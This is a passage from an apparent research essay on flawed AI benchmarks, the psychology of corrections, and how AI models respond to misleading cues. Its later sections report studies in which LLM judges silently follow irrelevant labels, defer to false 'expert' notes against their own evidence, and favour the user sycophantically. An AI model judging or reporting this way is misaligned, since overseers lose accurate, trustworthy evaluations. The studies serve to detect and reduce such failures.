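- the test rests on assumptions that no longer hold
- the meaning of the task or its labels has changed over time

Reviewers then choose between full and partial deprecation. Full deprecation means nobody should use the benchmark to evaluate current or future models. Partial deprecation keeps the sound parts and repairs or removes the others. The criteria have no numerical thresholds, so two groups of reviewers could reach different decisions about a benchmark with 20% faulty tasks.

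The second stage is a public report that gives the reasons, the affected version, a timetable and any alternatives. It also covers how to interpret old scores and who may still use the benchmark, for example to study its faults. In the third stage, the organisation notifies users through the channels where the benchmark first appeared, and contacts important users directly. If an outside body makes the decision, the developers can appeal to independent experts and propose a repair instead.

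San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the European Union's AI Office could keep a list of deprecated safety benchmarks and require companies to update their published results. Peng and colleagues suggest having conferences require authors to check whether a dataset's creators have withdrawn it.

An official notice would help only if the alternative were better. To illustrate their procedure, San Joaquin and colleagues wrote a fictional notice for the original SWE-bench, based on its real faults. It takes effect in November 2025 and tells users to switch to SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI abandoned three months after that date. An organisation that issues such notices would therefore also need to audit the replacement and keep checking it as models improve.

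### When rankings survive a flaw

A benchmark with known faults may still rank models correctly. Suppose 20% of the tasks reject every solution, and two models can solve 90% and 80% of the sound tasks. They score 72% and 64%. Both scores are too low, but someone choosing between the models would still pick the better one.

The models' ranking can change if the fault affects them differently. The weaker model might have memorized the original solutions and therefore pass some of the faulty tasks. Passing 40% of them would add the eight points it needs to tie, and passing half would put it ahead with 74%.

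In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks, arguing that their rankings have been much more reliable than their scores. Models that did well on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, also tended to do well on other image datasets, although their accuracy varied between datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web data that was deliberately unlike ImageNet in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

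*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) found similar stability in the rankings of 47 older language models on four popular benchmarks. The researchers ranked the models on the original questions and again on paraphrased versions, which should give less of an advantage to a model that has memorised the wording. The two rankings correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. When the researchers added a model that others had deliberately contaminated with one benchmark's questions, it fell 17 places after paraphrasing, so the method could detect a large difference in contamination.

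A high correlation across 47 models can hide changes at the top. If only first and second place swap, Spearman's rank correlation is still 0.9999. The swap matters a great deal to someone buying the best model, even though it hardly matters to someone studying the whole field.

Hardt gives two reasons why stable rankings are less likely for today's language models. First, the ImageNet models were trained on the same data, while language models are trained on different and often secret collections, so one model's training data may include much more material that resembles the test than another's. His solution is to train every model on the same task-specific examples before testing it. Second, many rankings now combine several tests, which can make the order of the best models depend on which weak models are included.

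Suppose an index adds up each model's position on three tests, and the lowest total wins. Model A beats model B on the first test, and B beats A on the other two, so B leads with a total of 4 to A's 5. Then two weak models join. Both finish between A and B on the first test and below them on the others. B drops to fourth on the first test and its total rises to 6, so A takes the lead with its total still at 5.

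SWE-bench provides direct evidence against relying on rankings. When Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests, 61% of 2,186 failed solutions passed. If all these solutions were correct, each of the 30 leading submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks, and 28 would change rank, by up to ten places. This is an upper limit, since the new tests may have been loose enough to pass some incorrect solutions. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests for tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed solutions passed, although each submission gained only two to six tasks. Aggarwal and Hu also cite SWE-ABS, which made the tests stricter. About 20% of the solutions that had passed then failed, and all 30 submissions changed rank.

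Rankings become less reliable as models approach the maximum score on a benchmark, because the tasks that still separate them are more likely to be faulty. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges flagged 5% of the Verified tasks that nearly all the leading submissions solved, but 85% of those that none of them solved. GSM8K had the same problem, and revising it moved DeepSeek-R1 from near the bottom of the ranking to near the top.

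An imperfect common measure can still be better than none. *Benchmarking Culture*, an essay by a machine learning researcher, argues that the field progresses through shared data and common tasks, which let researchers demonstrate a method to others. Hardt agrees that benchmarks have driven progress, although Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable. Good replacements are also scarce. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, says that developers know much more about raising scores than about creating meaningful tests for the most advanced models. If everyone had followed OpenAI's February 2026 advice to switch benchmarks, they would have moved to one with at least as many overly strict tests and lost comparisons with older models.

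This defence works best for rough comparisons between models with clearly different scores. It does not help with decisions that depend on a model's absolute capability. For example, OpenAI uses coding benchmarks in its Preparedness Framework, the rules by which it judges whether a model could be dangerous. A test that underestimates every model by the same amount would rank them correctly, but OpenAI could still fail to notice when one crossed a danger threshold.

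## How people use evidence they know to be wrong

A person can learn that a benchmark score is too high, accept the correction and still overrate the model. This resembles what psychologists call the continued influence effect, in which people keep using information in their reasoning after accepting a correction. Experiments on the effect suggest that corrections usually help but often leave some influence behind. A visual illusion also persists when the viewer knows the truth, but reading a score table has less in common with it.

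### Illusions that survive knowledge

The Müller-Lyer figure has two lines of equal length with short fins at each end. On one line the fins fold back like arrowheads, and on the other they spread outwards. The second line looks longer to most Western viewers, even after they have measured both.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor used this illusion to argue that perception happens in separate modules, which have little or no access to a person's other beliefs. If the visual module could draw on everything the viewer knew, the lines should look equal to anyone who had measured them. Fodor also thought this separation was good for science. Researchers with rival theories can settle a dispute by experiment only if they agree on what they observed, which would be hard if each of them saw what their theory predicted.

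In *Is Vision Continuous with Cognition?*, Pylyshyn argues that early vision, the stage that works out the shapes and surfaces in view, is cognitively impenetrable, meaning that beliefs do not alter it. Beliefs can still affect what happens before that stage, by directing attention, and after it, when the person decides what the object is. Many experiments from the 1940s onwards seemed to show that needs and expectations change what people see. Hungry people, for instance, were more likely to see food. Pylyshyn attributes such results to attention or judgement rather than to changes in early vision.

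McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion*, reply that Fodor's favourite example is weaker than it looks. They cite a 1966 study in which Segall, Campbell and Herskovits tested people in 17 cultures and found that the strength of the illusion varied widely, with most people in some societies almost immune to it. McCauley and Henrich argue that what people see during their first two decades of life can reshape their vision. However, they knew of no evidence that the lines start to look equal soon after a viewer learns that they are.

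In *Cognition does not affect perception*, Firestone and Scholl (2015) counted more than 160 papers since 1995 that reported an effect of thoughts, feelings or wishes on sight, including claims that a heavy backpack makes hills look steeper and that desirable objects look closer. They argue that none of this evidence is compelling, because a handful of recurring flaws can explain the results. They also exclude effects that only change what reaches the eye. A person who wants to see darkness can close their eyes, but that doesn't show that wishes alter visual processing.

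Firestone and Scholl accept that experience can make vision more sensitive to certain shapes. People tend to see a familiar outline, such as a woman's profile, as an object in front of a background. This tendency disappears when the outline is upside down, even if they know what it shows, so it seems to depend on familiarity with the shape and not on knowledge. The cultural differences in the Müller-Lyer illusion could have a similar cause. McCauley and Henrich would count such an effect of experience as penetration and Firestone and Scholl would not, so they disagree partly about what the term means. In both accounts, knowing that the lines are equal does not make them look equal.

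A chart of benchmark scores differs from a visual illusion because the higher-scoring model's bar really is longer. Any mistake lies in what the reader infers about the model's ability. Pylyshyn gives understanding a newspaper as an example of a task in which new information readily changes what people do, and reading a score table is a similar task. Human vision doesn't prevent readers from correcting a score, though they may not correct it far enough.

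### The continued influence effect

In the usual experiment, participants read a series of short messages about an event. One message gives a cause, and a later one withdraws it. Participants then answer questions about what happened, and the researchers count how often the answers rely on the withdrawn cause. A comparison group never reads about that cause. Johnson and Seifert ran an early version in 1994 with a story about a fire and found that people still relied on the discredited information, as Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis recount in *Retractions*.

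Suppose a story about a fire first says that a cupboard contained cans of paint, and then says that the cupboard was empty. A participant may remember the correction and still blame burning paint when asked why there was so much smoke.

One explanation is that people build a mental model of the event, in which the paint explains both the fire and the smoke. The correction removes the paint from the model without supplying another cause. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory that people find such a gap uncomfortable and fill it with whatever information they have, even if they know it is wrong. Another explanation is that the original detail stays in memory and may come to mind without the correction. A correction that repeats the detail may also make it more familiar.

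Some apparent cases can be explained without faulty memory or reasoning. A participant who suspects that the correction is false can reasonably keep giving the original claim some weight. Researchers therefore have to establish that participants believed the correction before they can attribute the claim's continued influence to either.

If a gap in the mental model is the problem, a correction should work better when it fills the gap. For example, investigators might say that the cupboard was empty and that they found evidence of arson. The participant then no longer needs the paint to explain the fire. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* calls this a refutation, whereas a retraction only says that the information was wrong. It reports that refutations are more effective than simple retractions, and recommends giving an alternative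 that explains as much as the original claim and is about as complex.

The same theory may explain why some corrections work completely. Spearing and colleagues note that correcting false stories about a person often eliminates the stories' effect on what people think of that person. They suggest this is because such studies typically use several vague descriptions of behaviour, whereas withdrawing a false accusation about one specific event leaves a gap.

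Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, tested whether people can guard against the continued influence effect if they know about it. Giving some participants a detailed explanation of the effect at the start reduced their reliance on the outdated information but did not eliminate it. A general reminder that the media do not always check facts was less effective. Combining the detailed warning with an alternative explanation of the events worked better than the warning alone, but some influence remained.

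### Why the meta-analyses give such different numbers

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. Those on corrections seem to disagree widely, partly because they measure different things.

Suppose three groups rate their belief in a false claim from 0 to 100. People who have never heard the claim give it 20 on average, people who have heard it give it 60, and people who have also heard a correction give it 35. The correction effect is the 25-point drop from 60 to 35, and the persistence effect is the remaining 15-point gap between 35 and 20. Researchers often divide such differences by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary, and call the result *d*. If the standard deviation is 25 points, *d* is 1.0 for correction and 0.6 for persistence.

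In *Debunking*, a 2017 meta-analysis of 52 samples with 6,878 participants, Chan and colleagues found large effects for both correction (1.14 to 1.33) and persistence (0.75 to 1.06). In *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, Walter and Tukachinsky (2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and reported a single correlation of −0.05 for the influence that remained after correction.

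This figure is comparable only with the persistence effect. It is also on a different scale, since a correlation *r* between two groups of equal size converts to *d* as follows, ignoring the sign:

*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²) = 0.10 / √(1 − 0.0025) ≈ 0.10.

If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.10 means that the average person who has seen the correction believes the claim more strongly than 54% of people who never heard it. For a *d* of 0.75 to 1.06, the figure is 77% to 86%. Even after conversion, the two estimates of *d* differ by a factor of at least seven. The remaining difference presumably comes from which studies each team included and how it calculated their effects. Both analyses found that some influence remains, but its typical size is much less certain.

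Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from the source of the original claim. They worked less well when the original source was credible, when people had heard the claim several times, or when the correction came late. Chan and colleagues found that belief in a corrected claim persisted more when people had thought of their own reasons to support it.

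Evidence is mixed on whether detailed corrections work better. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement by the American Psychological Association, says that debunking works best when it explains in detail why the information is wrong. In the 2017 meta-analysis, detailed corrections were associated with larger correction effects, but also with more persistence of the false belief. Researchers may have written the most detailed corrections for the most stubborn claims, and a correlation across studies cannot rule this out.

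### The 2025 dispute over science misinformation

In 2023, Chan and Albarracin published a meta-analysis of 75 studies on correcting false scientific claims. They concluded that attempts to debunk such claims were, on average, unsuccessful (overall *d* = 0.11, not significantly different from zero).

In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), Butler, DeGutis and colleagues objected that this result came from pooling two different effects. Chan and Albarracin had counted correction as positive and persistence as negative, and averaged them. In the example above, if the corrected group had rated the claim at 40, both effects would be 20 points and the average would be zero, even though the correction had removed half of the false belief.

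Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares averaging the effects of correction and persistence to judging a diet by averaging the pounds lost with the pounds not lost. If a dieter wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five, the average would suggest that the diet had no effect. Simmons separated the two effects in the published data and found an average *d* of 0.48 for correction and −0.39 for persistence, but advises against quoting even these averages because the studies differ so much.

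Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defend the pooled figure as a measure of whether the correction outweighs the misinformation that remains, with zero meaning that the two are equal. They note that only 28% of the experiments measured both effects, so pooling let them use more of the evidence. They also found signs of publication bias in opposite directions, with weak effects seemingly missing from both the studies of correction and the studies of persistence. The pooled results looked more balanced, but opposite biases can cancel out without making the average easier to interpret.

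The two sides disagree less about the evidence than about how to summarise it. Chan and Albarracin's estimate of the correction effect is 0.39, which is clearly above zero. Butler and colleagues are right that a reader of the 2023 summary could easily conclude that corrections do nothing. They judged that 18 of 52 papers citing the meta-analysis had made that mistake, while Chan and Albarracin counted six. Even by the lower count, some researchers misread a summary number because they did not check what it measured, which also happens with benchmark scores.

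### Retractions in a simple betting task

Most experiments on corrections involve stories, so memory, trust and political views can all affect the result. Gonçalves and colleagues used coloured balls instead, which removed most of these influences. An earlier version of their paper was titled *Learning versus Unlearning*.

A box contains five balls. One is the "truth ball", which is equally likely to be yellow or blue, and the other four are "noise balls", two of each colour. Participants estimate the chance that the truth ball is yellow, and more accurate estimates make a bonus more likely. They see the colour of each ball drawn, but not whether it is the truth ball. Each ball goes back before the next draw.

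If the truth ball is yellow, three of the five balls are yellow and the chance of drawing yellow is 0.6. If it is blue, the chance is 0.4. A yellow draw therefore multiplies the odds that the truth ball is yellow by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and a blue draw divides them by 1.5. After one yellow and one blue draw, the odds are even.

If the participant then learns that the blue ball was a noise ball, only the yellow draw still counts, so the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the correct estimate is 60%. A participant who instead draws another yellow ball should give the same answer, because 1.5 × 1.5 / 1.5 = 1.5. The retraction and the new draw are equally informative, so any difference in response must come from how people handle retractions.

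On average, a new draw moved participants' estimates by 7.4 percentage points. An equivalent retraction moved them about half as much, by about 3.7 points. After a retraction, their estimates were still 3.2 points away from those they gave when they had never seen the retracted ball.

Gonçalves and colleagues argue that retractions are harder to process because their meaning is indirect. Participants can treat a yellow ball directly as evidence about the truth ball, but when they learn that an earlier ball was noise, they have to recall its colour and work out what their estimate would be without it. In support of this, the paper reports that participants took longer over retractions and made larger errors. They did better when the retraction concerned the latest ball, because they could return to their previous estimate.

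Forgetting is unlikely to be the main cause, because the earlier draws stayed on the screen in the main version of the experiment. The effect also appeared when participants gave an estimate only at the end of each round, and among those who were good at quantitative tasks. The experiment does not show how large the effect would be outside the laboratory, where people may have stronger reasons to defend a belief but also more time to calculate.

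### Warnings about deepfake videos

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) studied people who knew from the start that the evidence was fake. In the first two experiments, participants watched a video of a fictional local official confessing to taking a bribe. In the third, they watched a fictional vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. Some participants first read a specific warning that the video was a deepfake, an AI-made or AI-altered video of something that never happened.

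The table gives the share of people who judged the person guilty and cited the content of the video as a reason. The control group saw a version in which background noise covered the confession.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in total | 175 | 275 | 223 |
| Deepfake, no warning | Not tested | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 53.3% | 47.1% | 56.0% |
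| Warned and thought the video was fake | 53.8% | 44.7% | 50.0% |
| Control group | 12.0% | 10.4% | None |

The warning had a substantial effect, but about half of the people who received it still relied on the confession. The share was similar among those who said they thought the video was fake, so disbelief in the warning does not seem to explain the result. (For Experiment 2, that row also includes people who had received only a general warning.)

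The groups were small, with 34 to 75 people receiving the specific warning in each experiment. Experiment 3 had no control group, so it cannot show how many people would have judged the influencer guilty without the confession. Those who "thought the video was fake" include people who answered "maybe" as well as "probably" or "definitely", so some were far from certain.

A bigger problem is that the task asked participants to judge a fictional character by a fake video inside a fictional story. People watching a film will call a character guilty even though they know an actor is playing the part, and some participants may have answered in the same way. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, although participants' written explanations gave no sign of it.

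Spearing and colleagues found a similar pattern in two larger experiments with 1,250 participants each. In a fake podcast clip, a witness accused a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. Warned participants thought the politician less likely to be guilty than unwarned participants did, but more likely than people who had not seen the clip. In the second experiment, the researchers combined the warning with an introduction that included the witness's fraud convictions. This combination reduced the clip's influence by only about half, compared with an unwarned group that heard the witness was a respected doctor.

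The fictional setting is a problem in this study too. Participants were warned only that the content was "likely to be false", so they could reasonably have given the accusation a little weight. The larger samples make it more certain that some influence remains, but they do not show that all of it is irrational.

General warnings can make people more sceptical of real evidence as well as fake evidence. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a reminder that deepfakes exist lowered the average guilt rating for the fake video from 2.14 to 0.73, on a scale from −3 to 3, and for a real video of the same confession from 2.18 to 1.49. The reminder did not make people more likely to identify the fake video.

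### From corrected claims to score tables

The researchers recruited members of the public online for the ball-drawing and deepfake experiments. None of the experiments described here tested peer reviewers or machine learning researchers with benchmark results. Applying the findings to these groups is therefore an inference, which is stronger for some parts of their work than for others.

The ball-drawing task is the closest match, because news that a benchmark contains a cue is indirect in the same way as a retraction. Readers can't use it to judge a model's ability until they work out what the score would have been without the cue. In the earlier example, a cue raised one model's score from 0.70 to 0.79, and a better model that ignored the cue scored 0.75. A reader who makes only half of the necessary correction will put the first model at 0.745, almost equal to the second, which is really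 five points ahead. The figure of one half comes from a very different task, so this example shows what a partial correction could do and does not predict how much reviewers would correct.

A reader can correct a flawed score with arithmetic, which someone looking at an illusion cannot do. Once the reader uses the corrected score of 0.70 in the comparison, it no longer matters whether 0.79 still feels right. This works only if the reader knows how much the flaw changed the score and takes the trouble to do the calculation. Participants in the deepfake studies could not make such a correction, because no formula converts a fake confession into a correct guilt rating.

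Many audits identify a flaw without giving corrected scores. The finding that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken shows that the scores are unreliable, but not what any model should have scored. Like a bare retraction, it offers no replacement for the old score, so readers may keep using it. Jain's rerun of the same benchmark did provide a replacement, giving Opus 4.8 Max 73.0% instead of 87.1%. If the research on alternative explanations carries over, publishing a corrected score beside the old one should reduce reliance on the old score more than a note about the flaw would. A general remark that benchmarks have limitations should help least, and might also reduce trust in sound benchmarks.

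Several conditions that weaken corrections are common in this field. A high score often comes from a well-known company, appears in many announcements and circulates for months before anyone audits the test. By then, readers may have come up with their own explanations for the score. But corrections tend to work better when the original source makes them, and OpenAI itself withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

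Expertise could weaken or strengthen the effect seen in the ball-drawing task. Researchers understand how scores work and can do the calculation, but skill with numbers did not remove the effect there. Some researchers also have a stake in the result, which the participants did not. Scientists keep citing retracted papers. Gonçalves and colleagues report that seven of the ten most cited retracted papers each received more than a hundred citations after retraction. However, some citing authors may not have known about the retraction, and others may have cited the paper to criticise it.

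A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether inflated scores still influence reviewers who know about the flaw. Researchers would randomly assign reviewers to four groups and ask them to choose between two models. The first group would see only the corrected scores, the second the inflated scores with no comment, the third the inflated scores with a note about the flaw, and the fourth the inflated scores with both the note and the corrected scores. If the third group chose the wrong model more often than the first, even among reviewers who could explain the flaw, this would be evidence that the inflated scores still influenced them. The difference between the third and fourth groups would show how much adding the corrected scores helps.

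## How models respond when told that a cue is misleading, and how this compares with people

A warning in a model's prompt often weakens the effect of a misleading cue but rarely removes it, and it can make the model overcorrect. People also respond only partly to corrections, as the ball-drawing and deepfake experiments showed. The evidence on models comes mainly from visual illusions and LLM judges. In the illusion experiments, the wording of the question mattered more than the facts in the prompt.

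### Asking how an illusion looks and what is true

A vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text, may say that one line of the Müller-Lyer figure looks longer because of the picture itself or because its training data included many descriptions of the figure. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tried to separate these possibilities with new drawings of 25 illusions.

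Each illusion had three versions. The normal version contained the illusion, and the control left out whatever causes it, such as the fins on the Müller-Lyer lines. For 13 illusions, the reversed version favoured the opposite answer, for example by swapping the fins between the two lines. The other 12 used a yes/no question, such as whether some lines look parallel, and their reversed version was another form of the illusion with the same expected answer. Watanabe drew each version four times with different colours, sizes and positions, for a total of 300 images.

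The prompts formed a ladder of eight steps. For the Müller-Lyer figure, they were:

- a false fact, that the line the illusion makes look shorter is actually slightly longer
- a neutral question about which line looks longer
- a warning not to be fooled by appearances
- a question about which line is actually longer
- a statement that the picture is an illusion
- the kind of illusion
- the name of the illusion
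- the truth, that the lines are the same length

Every prompt asked how the picture looked, except the one that asked which line is actually longer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 each answered with thinking (reasoning before the answer) off and on, making four settings. Each prompt had three wordings, and Watanabe gave the model each wording 16 times per image, each time in a new conversation. That gave 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 = 115,200 answers per setting and 460,800 in total.

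The share of illusion answers can be misleading on its own. After stating the truth, the prompt asked "Even so, which line looks longer?", which invites the model to name a line, and a model may simply prefer the word "top". Watanabe therefore also measured direction, *D*, for the 13 illusions with two sides:

*D* = answers naming the illusion's side / all answers naming a side

*D* is calculated over the normal and reversed images together. A model that always answers "top" gives the answer the illusion predicts in one version but not in the other, so its *D* is 0.5. If every answer follows the fins, *D* is 1.

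| Setting | Illusion answers when asked for the physical fact | Illusion answers when told the truth and asked about appearance | *D* when told the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 0.55 |
| Haiku, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 0.77 |
| Sonnet, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 0.81 |
| Sonnet, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 0.85 |

Asking the models for the physical fact nearly eliminated illusion answers. When the prompt stated the truth and then asked about appearance, 71% to 89% of answers still followed the illusion. Telling the models that the picture was an illusion, or giving its kind or name, did not reduce illusion answers either. Warning the models not to be fooled did reduce these answers, especially with thinking on.

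When a model is asked how something looks, an answer that matches the illusion is not necessarily a mistake. A person who has measured the lines would also say that one still looks longer. The high figures therefore don't show that the models rejected the truth.

*D* helps to show which answers depended on the picture. Haiku without thinking gave many illusion answers, but its *D* of 0.55 means that the fins had little effect on which side it chose. Sonnet's answers mostly followed the fins. With thinking on, Sonnet's *D* had a 95% confidence interval of 0.74 to 0.96.

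The results with the false fact support the same conclusion. On control images, 84% of Sonnet's answers that named a side matched the false statement. On illusion images, 81% to 87% of such answers across the four settings contradicted the statement and followed the illusion.

### What the control images reveal

For yes/no questions, Watanabe subtracted the share of illusion answers on the control images from the share on the illusion images. A model that answers from the general look of a famous figure should score close to zero. In the Kanizsa figure, for example, people see a triangle between three notched discs. When the notches face outwards, people see no triangle, but the models still reported one in 90% to 100% of their answers. The models also reported movement in a control version of the Ouchi pattern, which seems to shimmer in its usual form.

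Both influences appeared in responses to the "rotating snakes", a still picture that seems to turn. In 92% to 100% of their answers, the models said the control version rotated, so they were partly responding to a familiar design. But Sonnet with thinking also named the direction that the shading should produce, with a *D* of 0.99 on the neutral question. Haiku named the same direction regardless of the shading.

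By these measures, the picture itself affected Sonnet's answers for 16 of the 25 illusions when it had thinking on and had been told the truth. The figure was 13 for Sonnet without thinking, 14 for Haiku with thinking and 6 for Haiku without it.

Two explanations fit these results. The models' image processing may distort the comparison, much as human vision does, even when the models are told the truth. Or the models may have learned how people describe such pictures. The new drawings and reversed versions make it unlikely that the models were only recalling a particular image, but a model that had learned the general rule that people see lines with outward fins as longer would pass both checks. Watanabe concludes that the data cannot separate the two explanations. The study also tested only two models from one developer and collected no answers from people.

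The models could have given their near-perfect answers about physical facts by recalling that the compared lines in Müller-Lyer figures are equal, because they were equal in every illusion image. Some control images had a real 10% difference in length, which the models detected at least 99% of the time in every setting except Haiku without thinking (77%). But those images had no fins, so they did not test whether the models could see a real difference inside a familiar illusion.

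### Warnings that models over-apply

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, ran that test on older models. They altered 27 classic illusions so that the lines, circles or colours actually differed, but kept the surroundings that cause the illusion. A model got credit only if it correctly answered both a question asking whether the two things were the same and the opposite question.

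GPT-5 scored 92% on the original illusions and 4% on the altered ones, where it kept giving the textbook answer that the two things were equal. When the researchers removed the surroundings, it scored 97% on equal pairs and 52% on unequal ones, so poor vision explains only part of the failure. In another test, they showed it Müller-Lyer fins with no lines, and it still answered that the lines were equal.

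The researchers then told the models to ignore their prior knowledge and judge only what was visible. On illusions of size and length, the instruction had these effects:

| Model | Originals, before | Originals, after | Altered images, before | Altered images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 14% | 2% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72% | 54% | 30% | 52% |

GPT-5 had therefore been able to detect many of the differences, but the instruction also made it get most of the originals wrong. Its average score, with the two kinds of image weighted equally, fell from 50% to 40%. It still scored 100% on equal pairs without the surroundings, so it had not simply switched to answering "different". Sun and colleagues argue that the instruction made it switch from relying on memory to relying on vision. GPT-5 may instead have treated the instruction as a hint that the textbook answer was wrong.

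An earlier paper, *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024), found a similar problem with a much shorter prompt. Ullman made trick-free look-alikes of ten famous illusions, such as an ordinary duck in place of the drawing that can be either a duck or a rabbit. Claude 3, GPT-4o and Gemini Pro treated most of the look-alikes as illusions. When Ullman added "In the following visual illusion" to the question, the models treated all or nearly all of the look-alikes as illusions and also did worse on plain control images.

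The added phrase was false for the look-alikes, so the models were partly following a misleading prompt. A person told the same thing might hesitate but would still see that one arrow was far longer than the other. The experiment used only ten illusions and models that are now old, but it shows that naming a possible error can make a model report that error where it does not exist.

Warnings can also make models overcorrect when they judge people. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 both sides of 60 disputes and labelled one side as the user's. They then swapped the labels without changing the text and measured how far the model favoured the user by the change in the log-odds of choosing a side, where zero means no favouritism.

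GPT-4.1 favoured the user by 9.3 on this scale. When told not to be sycophantic, it favoured the other party by 5.9. When asked to ignore which side was the user's, it showed less bias towards the user, but the bias did not reverse.

### Cues that LLM judges do not mention

An operator can warn an LLM judge about a cue only after noticing that the judge uses it, and the judge's explanations may not reveal that it does. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose between pairs of answers or stories and briefly explain each choice. They added labels stating who had written each text, or when, and then swapped the labels.

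On 100 pairs of answers to general questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950. With the dates swapped, it chose the same answers 42% of the time. It chose the first answer 62% of the time when that answer's author was described as an expert and the other author as unknown, compared with 44% when the descriptions were swapped. Swapping the dates shifted Gemini's choices less, by 16 percentage points on the answers and 4 on stories.

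The judges cited qualities such as clarity and completeness in their explanations and never mentioned a label. With only 100 pairs, some of the smaller shifts could be due to chance, and a date can be relevant to a factual answer. But anyone who read only the explanations would have missed even the 30-point shift. The researchers found it by changing the label and keeping the text the same, as in the paired tests used to find shortcuts.

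### Warnings and self-critique for LLM judges

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested what happens when the operator knows about the cue. They studied seven biases in three judges, with 500 items per bias. To test for bias towards authority, they had another model add invented citations and academic language to wrong answers and make correct answers sound casual.

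The ordinary prompt already included an instruction to avoid any potential bias. In one condition, the researchers added a warning that named and described the particular bias. In another, the judge gave a verdict under the ordinary prompt, then reviewed it critically for signs of that bias and decided again. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Irrelevant cue | Ordinary prompt | Specific warning | Self-critique |
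|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| Positive tone | 86.4% | 90.8% | 89.8% |
| Order of the answers | 87.4% | 85.6% | 91.8% |
| Length | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| Majority opinion | 95.4% | 96.8% | 97.4% |
| Polished formatting | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| Confident phrasing | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |

The figures are accuracy, except those for answer order, which are how often the judge gave the same verdict after the answers were swapped. The warning helped most with invented authority, where it also raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b from 71.2% to 82.8% and of the smaller Gemma 4 from 51.0% to 74.8%.

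Across the three judges, the warning raised the score in 13 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, lowered it in seven and made no difference in one. Most of the falls were too small to distinguish from chance. Self-critique raised 20 of the 21 scores, but it was less effective than the warning at countering the invented-authority bias. Opus 4.6 made 106 errors on that bias with the ordinary prompt. The warning corrected 62 of them, and self-critique corrected 28.

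Self-critique often failed because the judge identified a false claim but still justified its verdict. In one example, the question was what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed. The correct answer was a hesitant statement that there was no link with the MMR vaccine, while the wrong one cited the 1998 paper. Opus 4.6 had chosen the wrong answer. On review, it noted that the paper was fraudulent, but attributed its choice to that answer addressing the question more directly. The warning avoided this problem because the judge received it before forming a verdict.

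In the authority test, the invented citations were always in the wrong answer, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would score 100%. The rise from 78.8% to 90.6% could therefore partly reflect a blanket distrust of citations. To check this, the researchers would need to add items where the correct answer has a genuine citation.

A separate model trained to spot bias did not generalise well to new biases either. Yin and colleagues tested an existing critic trained on four of the seven biases. On the other three, its feedback made the judges less accurate in five of nine cases. A written warning is easier to adapt because the operator only has to describe the new bias.

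### False notes and judges that can check

A judge with tools can check whether an AI agent did its work, for example by opening the files it changed. This should make the judge depend less on cues in the prompt. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five sets of tasks. Four judges examined completed work, with and without a note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed it.

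For each item, the researchers first took the majority of three verdicts without a note. They then added a note contradicting that majority verdict and took the majority of three more. In the worst combination of judge and tasks, the note reversed 40% of the initially correct majority verdicts.

In one task, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without a note, the judge confirmed that all the records were there and passed the work. With a note saying that the agent had failed, the judge ran similar checks and concluded, "The database evidence strongly indicates the migration was completed successfully". But it then wrote, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence", and failed the work.

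Three models compared the judges' records to classify the harmful reversals. They judged that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had reached the right conclusion and then overridden it in 67% of its harmful reversals, and that Claude Opus 4.7 had done so in 75%. The two other judges more often stopped checking too early or invented a reason for the new verdict. These percentages are less certain than the reversal rates because they depend on the models' judgement. Opus 4.7 was also one of the three classifiers and broke three-way ties.

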